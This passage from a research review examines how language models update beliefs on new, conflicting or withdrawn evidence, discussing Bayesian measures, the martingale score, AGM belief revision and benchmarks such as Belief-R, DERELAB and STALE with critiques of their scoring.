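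This seems to contradict the low slopes that Imran and colleagues found, but here the researchers, not the model, set the strength of the evidence. They assumed that the check warranted a probability of 90% for the answer it supported. When they reanalyzed the same model answers with other assumptions, the exponent was 1.46 at 51% and 0.70 at 99%. Even at 90%, combining all the problems in one regression gave 1.03 instead of 1.16. So the data can't show whether the models updated too much or too little unless someone establishes how reliable the models should have considered the check.

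The single exponent is also partly a convenience. Farmer and colleagues found that when the initial probabilities are nearly equal, their method can't separate the weight of the prior from that of the evidence. The models also answered over 99% of the questions correctly, so hardly any cases required a model to abandon a wrong answer it believed.

To test repeated updates, the researchers gave GPT-4 seven rounds of simulated feedback on 198 questions. The exponent fell from 0.84 in the first round to 0.54 in the last. If the law holds, the initial belief would keep only about 13% of its influence (the product of the seven exponents), which would be a strong recency effect. But GPT-4 had less room to move as it approached certainty, which may explain part of the fall. The 0.84 isn't comparable with the 1.16, since both the model and the procedure were different.

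Farmer and colleagues prove that, with the same evidence at every step, beliefs settle if the exponent stays below 1 and keep moving towards certainty if it is 1 or more. They regard the falling exponent as a sign of stability. But whether a belief should settle depends on whether the later feedback is new. Seven independent checks that agree should bring a reasoner close to certainty, but repeating the same check should have no further effect.

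### Predicting the next update

Another test needs no likelihoods. It uses the martingale property, which is that a reasoner's present belief equals the average of its possible future beliefs, weighted by how likely each one is. Suppose a reader gives the sale a 75% chance and is waiting for tomorrow's newspaper. The chance of a story is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1, or 70%, and a story would raise the belief to 96%. Without a story, the belief would fall to 25%. The weighted average of these two beliefs is 75%, the same as the reader's present belief.

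The reader's confidence is more likely to rise than fall, but a rise would be small and a fall large, so the average change is zero. A reader who expected to be more confident tomorrow, on average, would already have a reason to be more confident today.

He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, turned this into a regression over many questions.

change in belief = M × prior belief + constant + error

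The coefficient M, called the Martingale Score, should be zero. If it is positive, high beliefs tend to rise relative to low ones, which He and colleagues call belief entrenchment. With a score of 0.10, the gap between a claim at 80% and another at 20% widens by an average of 6 percentage points at each step of reasoning.

They tested six models, including GPT-4o, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4, on three kinds of question. The first kind were forecasting questions from Metaculus and Polymarket. The second kind came from the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView, where people post opinions and invite counterarguments. For the third kind, the model decided whether a conference should accept a paper, given its abstract and reviews. The models either reasoned step by step (chain of thought) or debated a copy of themselves that took the opposite side. The table shows averages over the six models and three system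 prompts.

| Questions | Chain of thought | Debate |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting | 0.04 | −0.01 |
| r/ChangeMyView | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| Paper decisions | 0.06 | 0.14 |

With chain of thought, 51 of the 54 scores were positive. The three negative scores were all for paper decisions, under a prompt instructing the model to argue only for its existing belief. He and colleagues report an average of 0.086 for these decisions, which is the scores' average if the minus signs are ignored. In forecasting, no score under debate differed significantly from zero.

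The prompts had the expected effect in forecasting with chain of thought. The average score was 0.06 when the prompt required one-sided arguments, 0.03 without a system prompt, and 0.02 when the prompt told the model to consider that it might be wrong. This pattern did not appear for the other two kinds of question. DeepSeek R1, the only one of the six models trained to reason at length, showed significantly less entrenchment than the others, which were all about equal.

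A positive score can come from sound reasoning. If a model starts out too cautious, at 60% where 80% would be right, thinking the question through should make it more confident. For forecasting, He and colleagues could check the probabilities against what happened, using the Brier score. This is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, so lower is better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. Combinations of model and prompt with Martingale Scores further from zero made worse forecasts. With chain of thought, the fitted line gave a Brier score slightly below 0.25 at a Martingale Score of zero and above 0.25 at 0.04. The researchers acknowledge that they did not establish this link for the paper decisions.

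GPT-4o, not the model being tested, estimated these beliefs. It read the model's reasoning and gave a probability after each step, under instructions to make its own assessment "as an independent third-party observer". A positive score could therefore mean that the model wrote increasingly one-sided arguments, or that GPT-4o gave too much credit to arguments for what it already believed. Two human raters and three other models agreed fairly well with GPT-4o, with correlations of 0.72 to 0.88, but the human raters had the same task as GPT-4o, so this agreement doesn't show whether the estimates reflect the tested model's beliefs or GPT-4o's own. Random error in GPT-4o's estimates is a less likely explanation for a positive score, because an initial estimate that is too high by chance tends to be followed by a fall, which lowers the score.

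He and colleagues studied only the model's own reasoning and introduced no new evidence, which is the main limitation for the question of contrary evidence. They measured whether reasoning strengthens a model's first impression. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* used the same property in a task where new measurements did arrive, and found over-reaction to the data instead. *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) applies the property to a model that treats its own outputs as further data. It cites earlier experiments with simple synthetic data in which language models violated the property.

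### Confidence when the evidence conflicts

Some tests measure only the direction in which a model's confidence changes. In *From Evidence to Belief*, Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025) checked whether supporting evidence raises confidence, opposing evidence lowers it and irrelevant evidence leaves it unchanged. They gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o questions with different versions of a supporting text. The conflicting version replaces each sentence of the original with one that conflicts with it. The contradictory version keeps the whole original and adds conflicting sentences for half of its sentences. The results below are for science questions and use the confidence the models stated.

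| Text with the question | GPT-3.5: confidence | Correct | GPT-4o: confidence | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.1% | 67.0% | 92.5% | 73.0% |
| Original | 94.3% | 84.1% | 98.6% | 91.5% |
| Conflicting | 82.7% | 57.2% | 87.5% | 67.5% |
| Contradictory | 94.5% | 84.7% | 97.7% | 90.5% |
| From another question | 71.4% | 53.0% | 86.1% | 70.0% |

The contradictory text had almost the same effect as the original. In a further experiment, adding more opposing sentences did not change confidence or accuracy, even when they equalled the original sentences in number. Kim and colleagues conclude that models favour correct information, especially where it agrees with what they learned in training. This can't be the whole explanation, because the text also helped the models answer questions they got wrong without it. A sentence that denies the right answer may still mention it, which would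 make the opposing sentences weaker evidence than they appear.

Irrelevant text should have a likelihood ratio of 1, but it lowered confidence more than conflicting text did. A prior weight below 1 would make a confident model less confident even when the text is irrelevant. Text from a different field did less harm than text from another question in the same field, so the models may have partly mistaken related material for evidence.

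The models also stated higher confidence when a text cited stronger evidence (a reputable source rather than an anonymous post), but their token probabilities didn't reliably show the difference. Citing the more reputable source also sometimes led to fewer correct answers.

These figures are hard to interpret because they measure confidence in whatever answer the model gives, and that answer can change. On school mathematics problems, conflicting text raised GPT-3.5's confidence from 74% to 93% while its accuracy fell from 8% to 2%. The model could have ignored the text and become more confident in its original answer, or accepted the text completely and become confident in a different wrong answer. The researchers would have had to track the probability of one fixed answer to tell which happened.

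### When exact Bayes does worse

*LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian* (Chen, Jörke and colleagues, 2026), a study from Apple, found that when a model's posterior disagrees with its other numbers, replacing it with the one that Bayes' rule gives often makes results worse.

The Apple researchers treated the model as an information processing rule, an idea from the statistician Arnold Zellner. Such a rule takes in a prior and likelihoods and produces a new set of probabilities. *From Bayes' Rule to Bayes Rules* (2026) shows that every rule except Bayes' loses information under Zellner's measure, although this result depends on the choice of measure. The information processing gap is the distance between the model's output and the Bayesian posterior, which the researchers calculated from the model's own prior and likelihoods for four fixed hypotheses.

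The gap doesn't show whether a model under-updated or over-updated. If a model's own probabilities imply 90%, an answer of 81% (under-updating) and an answer of 97% (over-updating) both have a gap of about 0.037 by Zellner's measure.

Chen and colleagues tried several ways for a model to take in evidence. Some gave nearly Bayesian updates, while others seemed to follow a rule of thumb the model had learned. The non-Bayesian updates often did better on the tasks than exact Bayes, so Chen and colleagues conclude that the models' probabilities are misspecified, meaning they don't describe the world correctly.

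Bayes' rule gives the best predictions on average if its inputs are right, so if it loses to a rule of thumb, some input must be wrong. In the example of the sale, suppose the newspaper is less reliable than the model says, and the true likelihoods are 70% and 30% instead of 90% and 10%. The right belief after the story is then 70%. The model's direct answer of 73% is nearly correct, while exact Bayes with the model's own likelihoods gives 90%. The model would then be accounting for the unreliability of newspapers when it updates on the story, but not when it states the two likelihoods. The same can happen when reports are not independent. If a second newspaper copies the first, a model that hardly reacts to it is closer to the truth than one that multiplies the likelihood ratios.

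So the low slopes that Imran and colleagues found may be partly a sensible correction for likelihoods that are too extreme. The result is also a problem for systems that take likelihoods from the model but do the updating in an outside program.

Coherent probabilities can also be badly wrong. Suppose a model's probabilities reflect the assumption that companies always deny their real deals, so the banker's denial has a likelihood ratio of 3 in favour of a sale. If the probability of a sale is 90% after the newspaper's story, the denial raises it to 96%, and each further denial raises it again, all perfectly coherently. Imran and colleagues give a simpler case, a model that assigns every possible token the same probability. Its expected and observed updates are always zero, so a test that measures only the difference between them gives it a perfect score. This is partly why they chose a correlation.

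*When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* distinguishes whether a model's probabilities are coherent from whether the model bases its decisions on them. One of its tests checks whether a model's probability for a patient with a detail missing equals the average of its probabilities with the detail filled in, weighted by how likely each value is. A model can fail this test and still base its decisions on the probabilities it states.

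## Benchmarks of logical belief revision

Logic problems also avoid the problem of missing likelihoods, because their premises either support a conclusion or don't. Researchers give a model some premises and ask whether a conclusion follows. They then add, change or remove a premise and ask again. The model should drop the conclusion if the premises no longer support it, and otherwise keep it. The researchers know the right answers, but they usually learn only whether the model gave them, not how much its confidence changed.

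### The AGM postulates

The standard theory of this kind of belief change is the AGM model, which Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson published in 1985. It represents a reasoner's beliefs as a set of sentences that includes everything they imply. The reasoner can add a sentence (expansion), give one up (contraction), or add a sentence and give up whatever contradicts it (revision). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006) lists six basic postulates for revision.

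| Postulate | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Success | The reasoner accepts the new sentence. |
| Consistency | The resulting beliefs don't contradict each other, unless the new sentence contradicts itself. |
| Inclusion | The reasoner adds nothing beyond what the old beliefs and the new sentence imply together. |
| Vacuity | If the new sentence contradicts nothing, the reasoner keeps every old belief. |
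| Extensionality | Logically equivalent sentences have the same effect. |
| Closure | The reasoner believes everything that the resulting beliefs imply. |

Suppose a model reads that a car is in front of the house, and then that the car has a flat tyre. These two facts are compatible, so the model breaks Vacuity if it answers that it no longer knows where the car is. It breaks Inclusion if it concludes that someone slashed the tyre.

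The postulates are much weaker when the new sentence contradicts an old belief. Suppose a scholar believes that her car is in front of the house and that Shakespeare wrote *The Tempest*. If she learns that the car isn't there, she could also give up her belief about Shakespeare without breaking any of the six postulates. AGM theory lets the reasoner choose which other beliefs to keep, and she may rank them by how much each is worth keeping.

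The right choice also depends on why the reasoner held a belief. In an example from the encyclopedia, Abe and Bob both believe that the Liberal Party will support a subsidy and that Ms Smith, a Liberal member of parliament, will vote for it. Abe holds the two beliefs independently, while Bob expects her to vote for it only if the party supports it. When they learn that the party won't support the subsidy, Abe should still expect her to vote for it, but Bob should not. A benchmark therefore has to state the reasons for beliefs in its premises so that each question has a single right answer.

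Success is the main difference between AGM revision and Bayes' rule. *From Doyle to AGM* (2026), a survey of the field, describes AGM revision as fully deferring to new input. In the company sale example, a reader who revises by "there is no deal" must stop believing in the sale. If the new sentence is only "a banker says there is no deal", it contradicts nothing the reader believes, so the reader keeps believing in the sale. Neither result corresponds to a fall from 90% to 75%. The encyclopedia calls Success the most controversial of the six postulates, and later versions of the theory let a reasoner reject a new sentence or accept only part of it.

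### Belief-R and its trade-off

*Belief Revision* (Wilie, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2024) introduced Belief-R, an early benchmark of whether language models revise their conclusions. The benchmark adapts the suppression task, which the psychologist Ruth Byrne used in 1989 to show that people drop valid inferences when they learn of a further condition.

Each item has three steps. The model first reads that a student will study late in the library if she has an essay to finish, and that she has one. It should conclude that she will study late. It then reads a third premise and chooses again between "she will", "she will not" and "she may or may not". If the third premise is that she will study late if the library stays open, the expected answer changes to "she may or may not", because the library might be closed. If the third premise is that she will study late if she has textbooks to read,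 the expected answer stays "she will", because having textbooks to read is just another reason to go.

Models from the GPT-4 series wrote the items from a collection of everyday causes and effects. Five people judged each item, and the researchers kept those on which at least four agreed. This left 1,074 items where the answer should change and 670 where it should stay the same.

Scores on the changed items alone would be misleading, because a model that switched to "may or may not" whenever it was given a third premise would get all of them right, regardless of the premise's content. When Park and colleagues tested ten open models on retractions in a simple selection task, the models were right in 93.1% of cases where the answer should change, but in only 46.7% of those where it should stay the same.

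Wilie and colleagues therefore averaged the accuracy on the two kinds of item. A model that always changed its answer, or never did, would score 100% on one kind and 0% on the other, for an average of 50%. They tested about 30 models, including GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B. Most of the smaller models that could handle the first two premises almost never changed their answer when they should have. The larger models did better, but averaged at most about 50%, no higher than either fixed strategy. Asking the models to reason step by step made little difference.

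Models that did well on items where the answer should change usually did badly on items where it should stay the same. Wilie and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between updating beliefs and maintaining them. We would expect this if the models differed mainly in how readily they choose "may or may not", and were all poor at telling the two kinds of premise apart. The harder items, which require reasoning backwards from the fact that she will not study late, fit this explanation, because on them the models were right more often when the answer should change and much less often when it should stay the same.

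The expected answers are also a problem. The question asks what must follow if the premises are true, and the first two premises, read strictly, imply that she will study late whatever the third one adds. The third premise contradicts nothing, so Vacuity also requires the model to keep the conclusion. People change their answer because they take the first premise to mean "normally" and know that nobody can study in a closed library. A model that keeps its answer may therefore be applying textbook logic rather than failing to revise its beliefs.

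### Benchmarks with formal answers

Later benchmarks mostly derive the right answer from stated rules instead of human judgments. Helwe, AlRashed and Orabona (2025) extended the test over several turns of conversation in *ReviseQA*. Each turn adds or removes facts and rules, and the model has to reassess its conclusion. They found that current models often became logically inconsistent as they updated.

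*AGM-Bench* (2026) tests the postulates directly on seven models, using 2,400 synthetic scenarios. It covers five of the six postulates in the table and replaces Closure with Preservation, which requires unrelated beliefs to stay stable. All the models usually satisfied Success and Consistency but systematically broke Inclusion and Preservation. So they accepted the new sentence but made mistakes about what else should change.

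The benchmark also tests a series of revisions. The AGM postulates barely constrain how one revision should affect the next, so the researchers added postulates by Darwiche and Pearl that do. Over several revisions, the models kept retracted information and dropped beliefs that the new evidence didn't affect. The reasoning models o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 handled single revisions better than ordinary chat models but got worse faster over a series.

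*DeltaLogic* (Dhanda, 2026) makes minimal edits to existing logic problems. Each edit adds a supporting premise, removes one, adds a fact that defeats the conclusion, or adds something irrelevant. Four small models answered "True", "False" or "Uncertain" before and after each edit, without writing out any reasoning.

| Model | Right before the edit | Right after it | Kept an outdated answer | Changed needlessly |
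|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 30% | 40% | 40% | 0% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 67% | 47% | 60% | 0% |
| Qwen3 4B | 65% | 45% | 60% | 0% |
| Phi-4-mini | 95% | 85% | 20% | 10% |

The first two models received 30 problems and the other two received 20, so a single problem can move a score by five points. The smallest Qwen model answered "Uncertain" to every problem after the edit. That was the correct answer when a premise had been removed, so it got all of those problems right.

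Qwen3 1.7B was right whenever the edit added support and wrong whenever it removed support or defeated the conclusion. Dhanda concludes that giving up a justified belief is harder than accepting a new one. AGM theory treats revision by contrary information as two operations, first removing the old belief and then adding the new one, which might explain the difference. But a model biased toward answering "True" would show the same pattern, so this result may have little to do with revision.

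A wrong answer after an edit can also mean that the model is bad at the logic. *Assessing the Belief Consistency of Large Language Models* (2026) avoids this problem with multiple-choice questions where any option is correct, so a model's consistency doesn't depend on its skill at the task.

### Failing to stay and failing to update

A model can often be right by luck when there are only two or three possible answers. *When Should Models Change Their Minds?* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) introduces BeliefTrack, a benchmark that instead requires the model to list every hypothesis the evidence still allows. In one task, the model works out a hidden rule about sets of three numbers, and in the other, it looks for a fault in an electrical circuit from instrument readings.

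Suppose there are three possible rules: the numbers ascend, their sum is more than 10, or the largest is at most 5 above the smallest. The model reads that 1, 2, 9 fits the hidden rule, which eliminates the third rule. Then it reads that 9, 5, 4 does not fit, which eliminates the sum rule and leaves only the ascending rule. Later it reads a correction that 9, 5, 4 does fit. The model now has to drop the ascending rule and bring back the sum rule.

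Xu and colleagues distinguish three errors:

- **Failed update:** the correct list changes after a correction, but the model gives a wrong one.
- **Failed stay:** further evidence leaves the correct list unchanged, but the model gives a wrong one.
- **Failed isolation:** the model gives the correct list, but not when the same evidence comes with an irrelevant remark, such as an appeal to authority.

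The table shows how often Qwen3.5 9B made each error.

| Error | Hidden rule | Circuit fault |
|---|---|---|
| Failed stay | 47% | 43% |
| Failed update | 60% | 63% |
| Failed isolation | 84% | 95% |

These rates are high partly because the researchers tried each item three times and counted it as a failure if any attempt failed. A 60% failure rate on this measure could mean that as few as 26% of single attempts failed. The older Qwen2.5 7B failed on 97 to 99% of items in every category. In a pilot study with irrelevant remarks, larger models also made errors on the hidden-rule task, with error rates of 47% for Qwen3.5-Plus, 32% for DeepSeek-V3.2 and 20% for GPT-5.2.

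The scoring only checks whether the list is correct, although the names of the errors suggest that a model moved too much or too little. For example, a model that repeated its wrong initial list would count as failing to stay, and one that eliminated too many rules after a correction would count as failing to update.

Xu and colleagues also asked the models to rank all the hypotheses. After a correction, hypotheses that should have come back into consideration often stayed near the bottom of the ranking, which suggests that the models held on to the earlier evidence. In other cases, a model ranked a correct hypothesis first but left it off its list. A prompt that explained how to keep track of the evidence did not reliably help, but reinforcement learning on the tasks greatly reduced the errors.

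### Confirmation bias in DERELAB

*DERELAB* (Sadhu, Shahad and Marino, 2026) provides the most detailed results. It tests whether models accept evidence that agrees with their current answer more readily than evidence against it. A program generates conversations about invented things, such as a "Kitylu", so that a model can't rely on what it learned in training. The program also calculates the correct answer after every message.

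Two thirds of the conversations concern the inheritance of properties, where members of a category share its properties unless stated otherwise. The rest concern chains of default rules. For example, a model might read that the Kitylu is red, that red objects are generally cubic, and that cubic objects generally float. It should conclude that the Kitylu floats. If it then reads that the Kitylu is an exception to the rule about red objects, that conclusion loses its support. After each update, the model answers "yes", "no" or "unknown" to the original question. In the default-rule tasks, it also classifies the update as strengthening the hypothesis, weakening it or having no effect.

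Sadhu and colleagues measured confirmation bias as the difference between a model's accuracy after supporting updates and after contrary ones, in cases where it had just answered "yes". They tested nine models, one of them both with and without reasoning, on 900 conversations. The table shows six of the ten configurations. The last column is the share of default-rule cases in which the correct answer changed but the model kept its first answer.

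| Model | Bias, default rules | Bias, inheritance | Kept first answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 94 points | 25 points | 43% |
| GPT-5 mini | 67 | 0 | 2% |
| Qwen3 32B | 67 | 30 | 48% |
| Qwen3 32B with reasoning | 1 | 7 | 3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 55 | 36 | 19% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 9 | 25 | 5% |

The bias was statistically significant in 17 of 19 combinations of model and task. The researchers left out GPT-5 mini on inheritance because it made no errors after supporting updates, which makes their other measure of bias undefined. The significant biases varied widely in size. On default rules, Qwen3 32B with reasoning had a bias of less than one point, while GPT-5.1 gave the right answer after only 3.5% of contrary updates.

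"Confirmation bias" may be too specific a name for this pattern. After a supporting update, a model that has said "yes" can normally be right by repeating its answer, but after a contrary update it must change its answer. A model that ignored all updates, or tended to say "yes" regardless of the evidence, would therefore seem extremely biased. Cases where a model answered "no" and then read supporting evidence would help separate these explanations, but Sadhu and colleagues excluded them from the analysis.

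#### Recognising a weakening without revising the answer

On default rules, GPT-5 mini correctly classified contrary updates as weakening the hypothesis in 95.4% of cases, but gave the right revised answer in only 20.3%. So in at least 75% of cases, it identified the direction of the evidence but got the answer wrong. Sadhu and colleagues conclude that the difficulty lies in revising the conclusion, not in understanding the evidence.

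The two answers can be consistent, since the banker's denial weakened the case for a sale without making a sale unlikely. A model that treats "generally" as a probability statement could likewise answer that the hypothesis is weaker but still true. Under the benchmark's rules, however, an exception blocks the conclusion completely.

The scoring may also explain part of the gap. When an exception breaks a chain of default rules, the benchmark seems to treat the conclusion as defeated and score "no" as correct. But if the Kitylu is not cubic, it might still float for some other reason, so "unknown" would be a sensible reply. Sadhu and colleagues report that several models kept answering "yes" in these cases. GPT-5 mini, however, kept its first answer in only 2% of the cases where the correct answer changed. If it often moved from "yes" to "unknown", that would explain its low accuracy and its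 correct judgment that the hypothesis had become weaker. It would also fit its near-perfect results on inheritance, where a contrary update is usually an explicit statement that a category lacks the property. Models can still guess the answer key, though, since Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3 32B with reasoning mostly agreed with it.

Llama 3.1 70B showed a similar gap: it recognised 85.1% of contrary updates, but only 14.9% of its revised answers were correct. It also answered "weakened" for 83.9% of negative-sounding updates that had no effect because the hypothesis had already failed. It was probably reacting to the negative wording, so its high recognition score is poor evidence that it understood the updates.

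#### Changing the order of the questions

In the standard version, the model judges whether the hypothesis holds before judging the effect of the update. When Sadhu and colleagues reversed this order for several open models, most became much worse at recognising contrary updates.

| Model | Recognised, standard order | Recognised, reversed order |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 97% | 26% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 89% | 21% |
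| Gemma 4 26B | 73% | 29% |
| Qwen3 32B | 80% | 41% |

The revised answers usually got worse too. The bias of Qwen3 32B without reasoning rose from 67 to 82 points, and that of Gemma 4 26B from about zero to 26. The researchers suggest that answering the main question first makes a model work through the chain, which helps with both questions. A simpler possibility is that a model that has just changed its answer from "yes" to "no" can use that change to identify the update as a weakening. Either way, a model's judgment of the evidence in the standard order is not independent of its answer.

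Reasoning reduced the bias in Qwen3 32B from 67 points to 1 on default rules and from 30 to 7 on inheritance. The comparison is fairly clean because the model is otherwise the same. But GPT-5 mini also reasons before it answers, and its measured bias on default rules was 67 points. The study tested only these two reasoning configurations, which is too few to tell how much of the improvement would carry over to other models.

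### What these scores say about the size of an update

Most of these benchmarks score only the chosen answer, so they miss any change in confidence that leaves the answer the same, such as the change caused by the banker's denial. When the conclusion should stay the same, they score a model as correct even if its confidence falls from 95% to 55% for no reason. The tests can show that a model failed to give up a conclusion, but not how much weight it gave to its prior or to the new evidence.

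These benchmarks also leave out evidence of moderate strength. The model must accept each new premise as true, except in some DERELAB items where a more reliable source overrules a less reliable one. A model that treats every new statement as certain could score very well, but it would over-update on weaker evidence, such as a banker's denial of a sale.

Sadhu and colleagues recorded probabilities in one part of DERELAB, where properties pass down a branching tree of categories. For several models, the probability of the correct answer fell as the update moved further from the category in question, by about 6 percentage points per step for Gemma 4 31B. But they measured the probability of whichever answer was correct at the time, so a perfect reasoner who switched from certainty in "yes" to certainty in "no" would score 100% both before and after the update.

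## What models do when earlier evidence is withdrawn

After a retraction, the right answer may change or stay the same, depending on what the remaining evidence supports. Park and colleagues tested language models on both kinds of case.

Their simplest task is the choice between candidates described earlier, in which priority decides first and the highest score second. Suppose A has 7 points, B has 9 and C has 5, and B has priority. The next message withdraws B's priority and repeats the question. B is still the right answer because it has the highest score. If A and B swapped scores, the right answer would change from B to A.

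### When the answer should stay the same

Park and colleagues gave pairs of cases like this to ten open-weight models from 2024 and 2025, with 4 to 32 billion parameters. They also adapted three existing benchmarks. In bAbI, the model uses reports of people's movements to work out where they are. In FOLIO and ProofWriter, it decides whether a conclusion is true, false or unknown given some premises. After the withdrawal, the models either answered directly or wrote a brief explanation first. The table shows their average accuracy.

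| Task | Before the withdrawal | Should stay, direct | Should change, direct | Should stay, explained | Should change, explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection | 100.0% | 46.7% | 93.1% | 74.5% | 91.8% |
| bAbI | 76.1% | 64.5% | 56.4% | 79.8% | 80.1% |
| FOLIO | 63.1% | 30.9% | 81.3% | 53.5% | 80.9% |
| ProofWriter | 52.7% | 28.6% | 42.3% | 41.2% | 58.4% |

The selection task gives the clearest result because the models made almost no errors before the withdrawal. A model that mistakenly treated B's loss of priority as disqualification would choose the better of the other two candidates, which is correct when the answer should change but wrong when it should stay the same. The average scores are roughly what we would see if the models made this mistake half the time, although individual models' scores ranged from 0.2% to 97.8% on the cases where the answer should stay the same.

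Some of the written explanations contain this mistake. In one case, candidate S had 837 points and X had 774, but after S lost priority, Gemma 3 27B chose X as having "the highest score at 774". Gonçalves and colleagues found the opposite in people, who moved too little after a retraction, but their participants gave probabilities, while the models here made a choice.

The two logic tasks are harder to interpret. When the correct answer should change, it always changes to "unknown", so a model that answered "unknown" after every withdrawal would get all of those cases right. A model that wrongly answered "unknown" before the withdrawal would also be right afterwards if it repeated that answer. This may be why accuracy on FOLIO was higher after withdrawals that changed the correct answer than before the withdrawal. In addition, the 500 FOLIO test problems are variants of only 24 originals.

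Still, accuracy on FOLIO halved when the answer should have stayed the same, even though the withdrawn premise could be irrelevant. In the paper's example, the premises are that every cat is an animal, Milo is a cat, and Anna is a teacher. Withdrawing the premise about Anna should not change the conclusion that Milo is an animal.

In ProofWriter, some models also treated a retraction as a denial. In one example, Qwen3 32B wrote that the premises no longer supported a statement, but then answered "false" instead of "unknown".

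bAbI shows the opposite pattern when models answered directly. If Mary moved to the kitchen and then to the garden, withdrawing the second report puts her back in the kitchen. The models were right less often in these cases than when the answer should stay. They had to return to a report that a later one had replaced, which may be harder than answering "unknown" or moving to the next candidate. The models therefore don't seem to have a general tendency to give up their answers after a withdrawal. The direction of the error depends partly on which wrong answer the task makes easy.

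### Withdrawing is not deleting

When a user withdraws a statement in a conversation with a language model, the statement and the model's first answer both stay in the prompt, followed by the withdrawal. The model also keeps the internal states it computed for the earlier text, which may already encode the old conclusion. To disregard the statement, the model has to discount all of this in response to the withdrawal message. A symbolic reasoning system can instead delete the withdrawn premise and derive its conclusions again from what is left.

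Park and colleagues tested which earlier material affects the new answer. They blocked attention, the mechanism through which a model draws on earlier tokens, between the last token of the prompt and either the evidence or the first answer. On the selection task, when the answer should stay the same, blocking the evidence lowered accuracy by 12.3 percentage points, while blocking the first answer raised it by 0.9. On FOLIO, neither made much difference. On bAbI, blocking both lowered accuracy by almost 40 points.

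These results are inconclusive. Other tokens in the prompt could still pass on information about the evidence, and once the model began its answer, it could attend to everything again. The comparison also used separate runs, so the first answers may have differed. The researchers also asked the models whether they needed to look at the evidence again. On three of the four tasks, the models reported less need to look again when the answer should stay the same, but these reports may not reflect what happens inside the models.

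In *When Retrieval Is Not Enough*, Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues (2026) more directly compared what models do when outdated text is absent and when they have to disregard it. They gave two models four numbered statements and the rule that a higher-numbered statement replaces a lower-numbered one about the same fact. One version had the current statement and three unrelated ones. The other swapped one of the unrelated statements for an outdated one.

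Qwen2.5 7B and Qwen3 14B both answered all 74 questions correctly without the outdated statement. With it, accuracy fell to 44.6% for Qwen2.5 7B and 87.8% for Qwen3 14B, and every error was the outdated answer.

This test replaces earlier statements rather than retracting them, and the outdated statements often match what models learn in training. In one example, the outdated statement names Pierre Beaumarchais as the author of *The Marriage of Figaro*, and the current one names Thomas Kyd. But training alone can't explain the errors, since both models answered "Thomas Kyd" when the outdated statement was absent. The outdated statement and what the models learned in training may reinforce each other.

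Models don't reliably correct false text even when directly instructed to. In *Unraveling Misinformation Propagation in LLM Reasoning* (2025), models that were given misinformation and told to correct it still followed the misinformation 31% of the time, on questions they could otherwise answer.

### Asking models to reconsider, and training them to

Park and colleagues tested whether better instructions would help five of their models. One instruction was to "keep the previous answer if it is still supported". When the answer should stay the same, instructions to judge from the remaining evidence raised direct accuracy by an average of 3.2 points, from 41.9%, while general advice to answer carefully raised it by 1.4 points. On the selection task, the gains were 8.6 and 7.0 points respectively, so most of the improvement there did not depend on mentioning the remaining evidence.

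Training had a much larger effect. The researchers fine-tuned the same five models on the correct answers after a withdrawal, using 500 examples for each of the three adapted tasks and 1,000 for the selection task. The table shows average direct accuracy on the cases where the answer should stay the same.

| Task | Before training | Trained on this task | Trained on the selection task |
|---|---|---|---|
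| Selection | 55% | 99% | 99% |
| bAbI | 68% | 100% | 74% |
| FOLIO | 21% | 57% | 27% |
| ProofWriter | 24% | 77% | 26% |

When models were trained and tested on the same task, their average accuracy also rose on cases where the answer should change, so they did not simply learn to repeat their first answer. But training on the selection task carried over only weakly to the other tasks, and on FOLIO it slightly lowered accuracy on cases where the answer should change.

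One reason may be that the selection task allows a shortcut. After the withdrawal, the right answer is always the candidate with the highest score. A model can learn to pick that candidate without learning anything general about retractions.

### Changes that nobody announces

A withdrawal is hard to miss when a message states it and repeats the question, but in ordinary conversation people often don't say that something they mentioned earlier no longer holds. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models notice such changes in long records of a user's conversations. Each of its 400 scenarios is a record of up to 150,000 tokens, containing an early remark and a later one that makes the first out of date.

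In some scenarios, both remarks are about the same thing. For example, a user who said they live in Seattle might later mention setting up utilities for a new apartment in Portland. In other scenarios, the model has to infer a consequence, as when a user who said they cycle to work later mentions a broken leg.

The researchers tested each scenario with three questions. In the cycling example, the first asks directly whether the user still cycles to work. The second asks for a bike maintenance plan "since the user rides a bike every day", and the third asks for a commute plan without mentioning the bike or the injury. Each table cell gives accuracy when both remarks concern the same thing, followed by accuracy when the model must infer a consequence.

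| System | Direct question | Outdated assumption | Ordinary request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92%, 69% | 30%, 14% | 71%, 55% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 76%, 42% | 4%, 3.5% | 39%, 23% |
| GPT-5.4 | 35%, 9% | 2%, 2% | 29%, 17% |
| GPT-4o mini | 30%, 9.5% | 0%, 0% | 11%, 1.5% |
| GPT-4o mini with CUPMEM | 91%, 89% | 78%, 75% | 32%, 43% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best of the models tested without a memory system, usually identified the change when asked about it directly but was much less likely to challenge a question that assumed the old situation. Failure to find the later remark can't explain all the errors. LightMem, a memory system built on GPT-4o mini, retrieved that remark for 77.5% of the direct questions and still got more than half of those wrong. While storing new remarks, it found the outdated memory in 60.5% of cases but classified only 3.3% of the memories it found as needing an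 update.

CUPMEM, the researchers' own prototype, works more like a symbolic system. When a new remark arrives, it searches for older memories the remark might affect, including those on other topics, and marks the ones that no longer hold. *PACMI* (2026) proposes a similar system that keeps outdated memories as history, because the user did once cycle to work.

Some of the errors in these tests may be reasonable updates. A request for a bike maintenance plan is some evidence that the user still rides, although a careful assistant would mention the injury. The hidden changes are not always certain, either. In one example, the user finds a bark scorpion in a boot, which is supposed to show that they no longer live in Portland, but they could be travelling. A model that became less confident about Portland without ruling it out would be updating sensibly.

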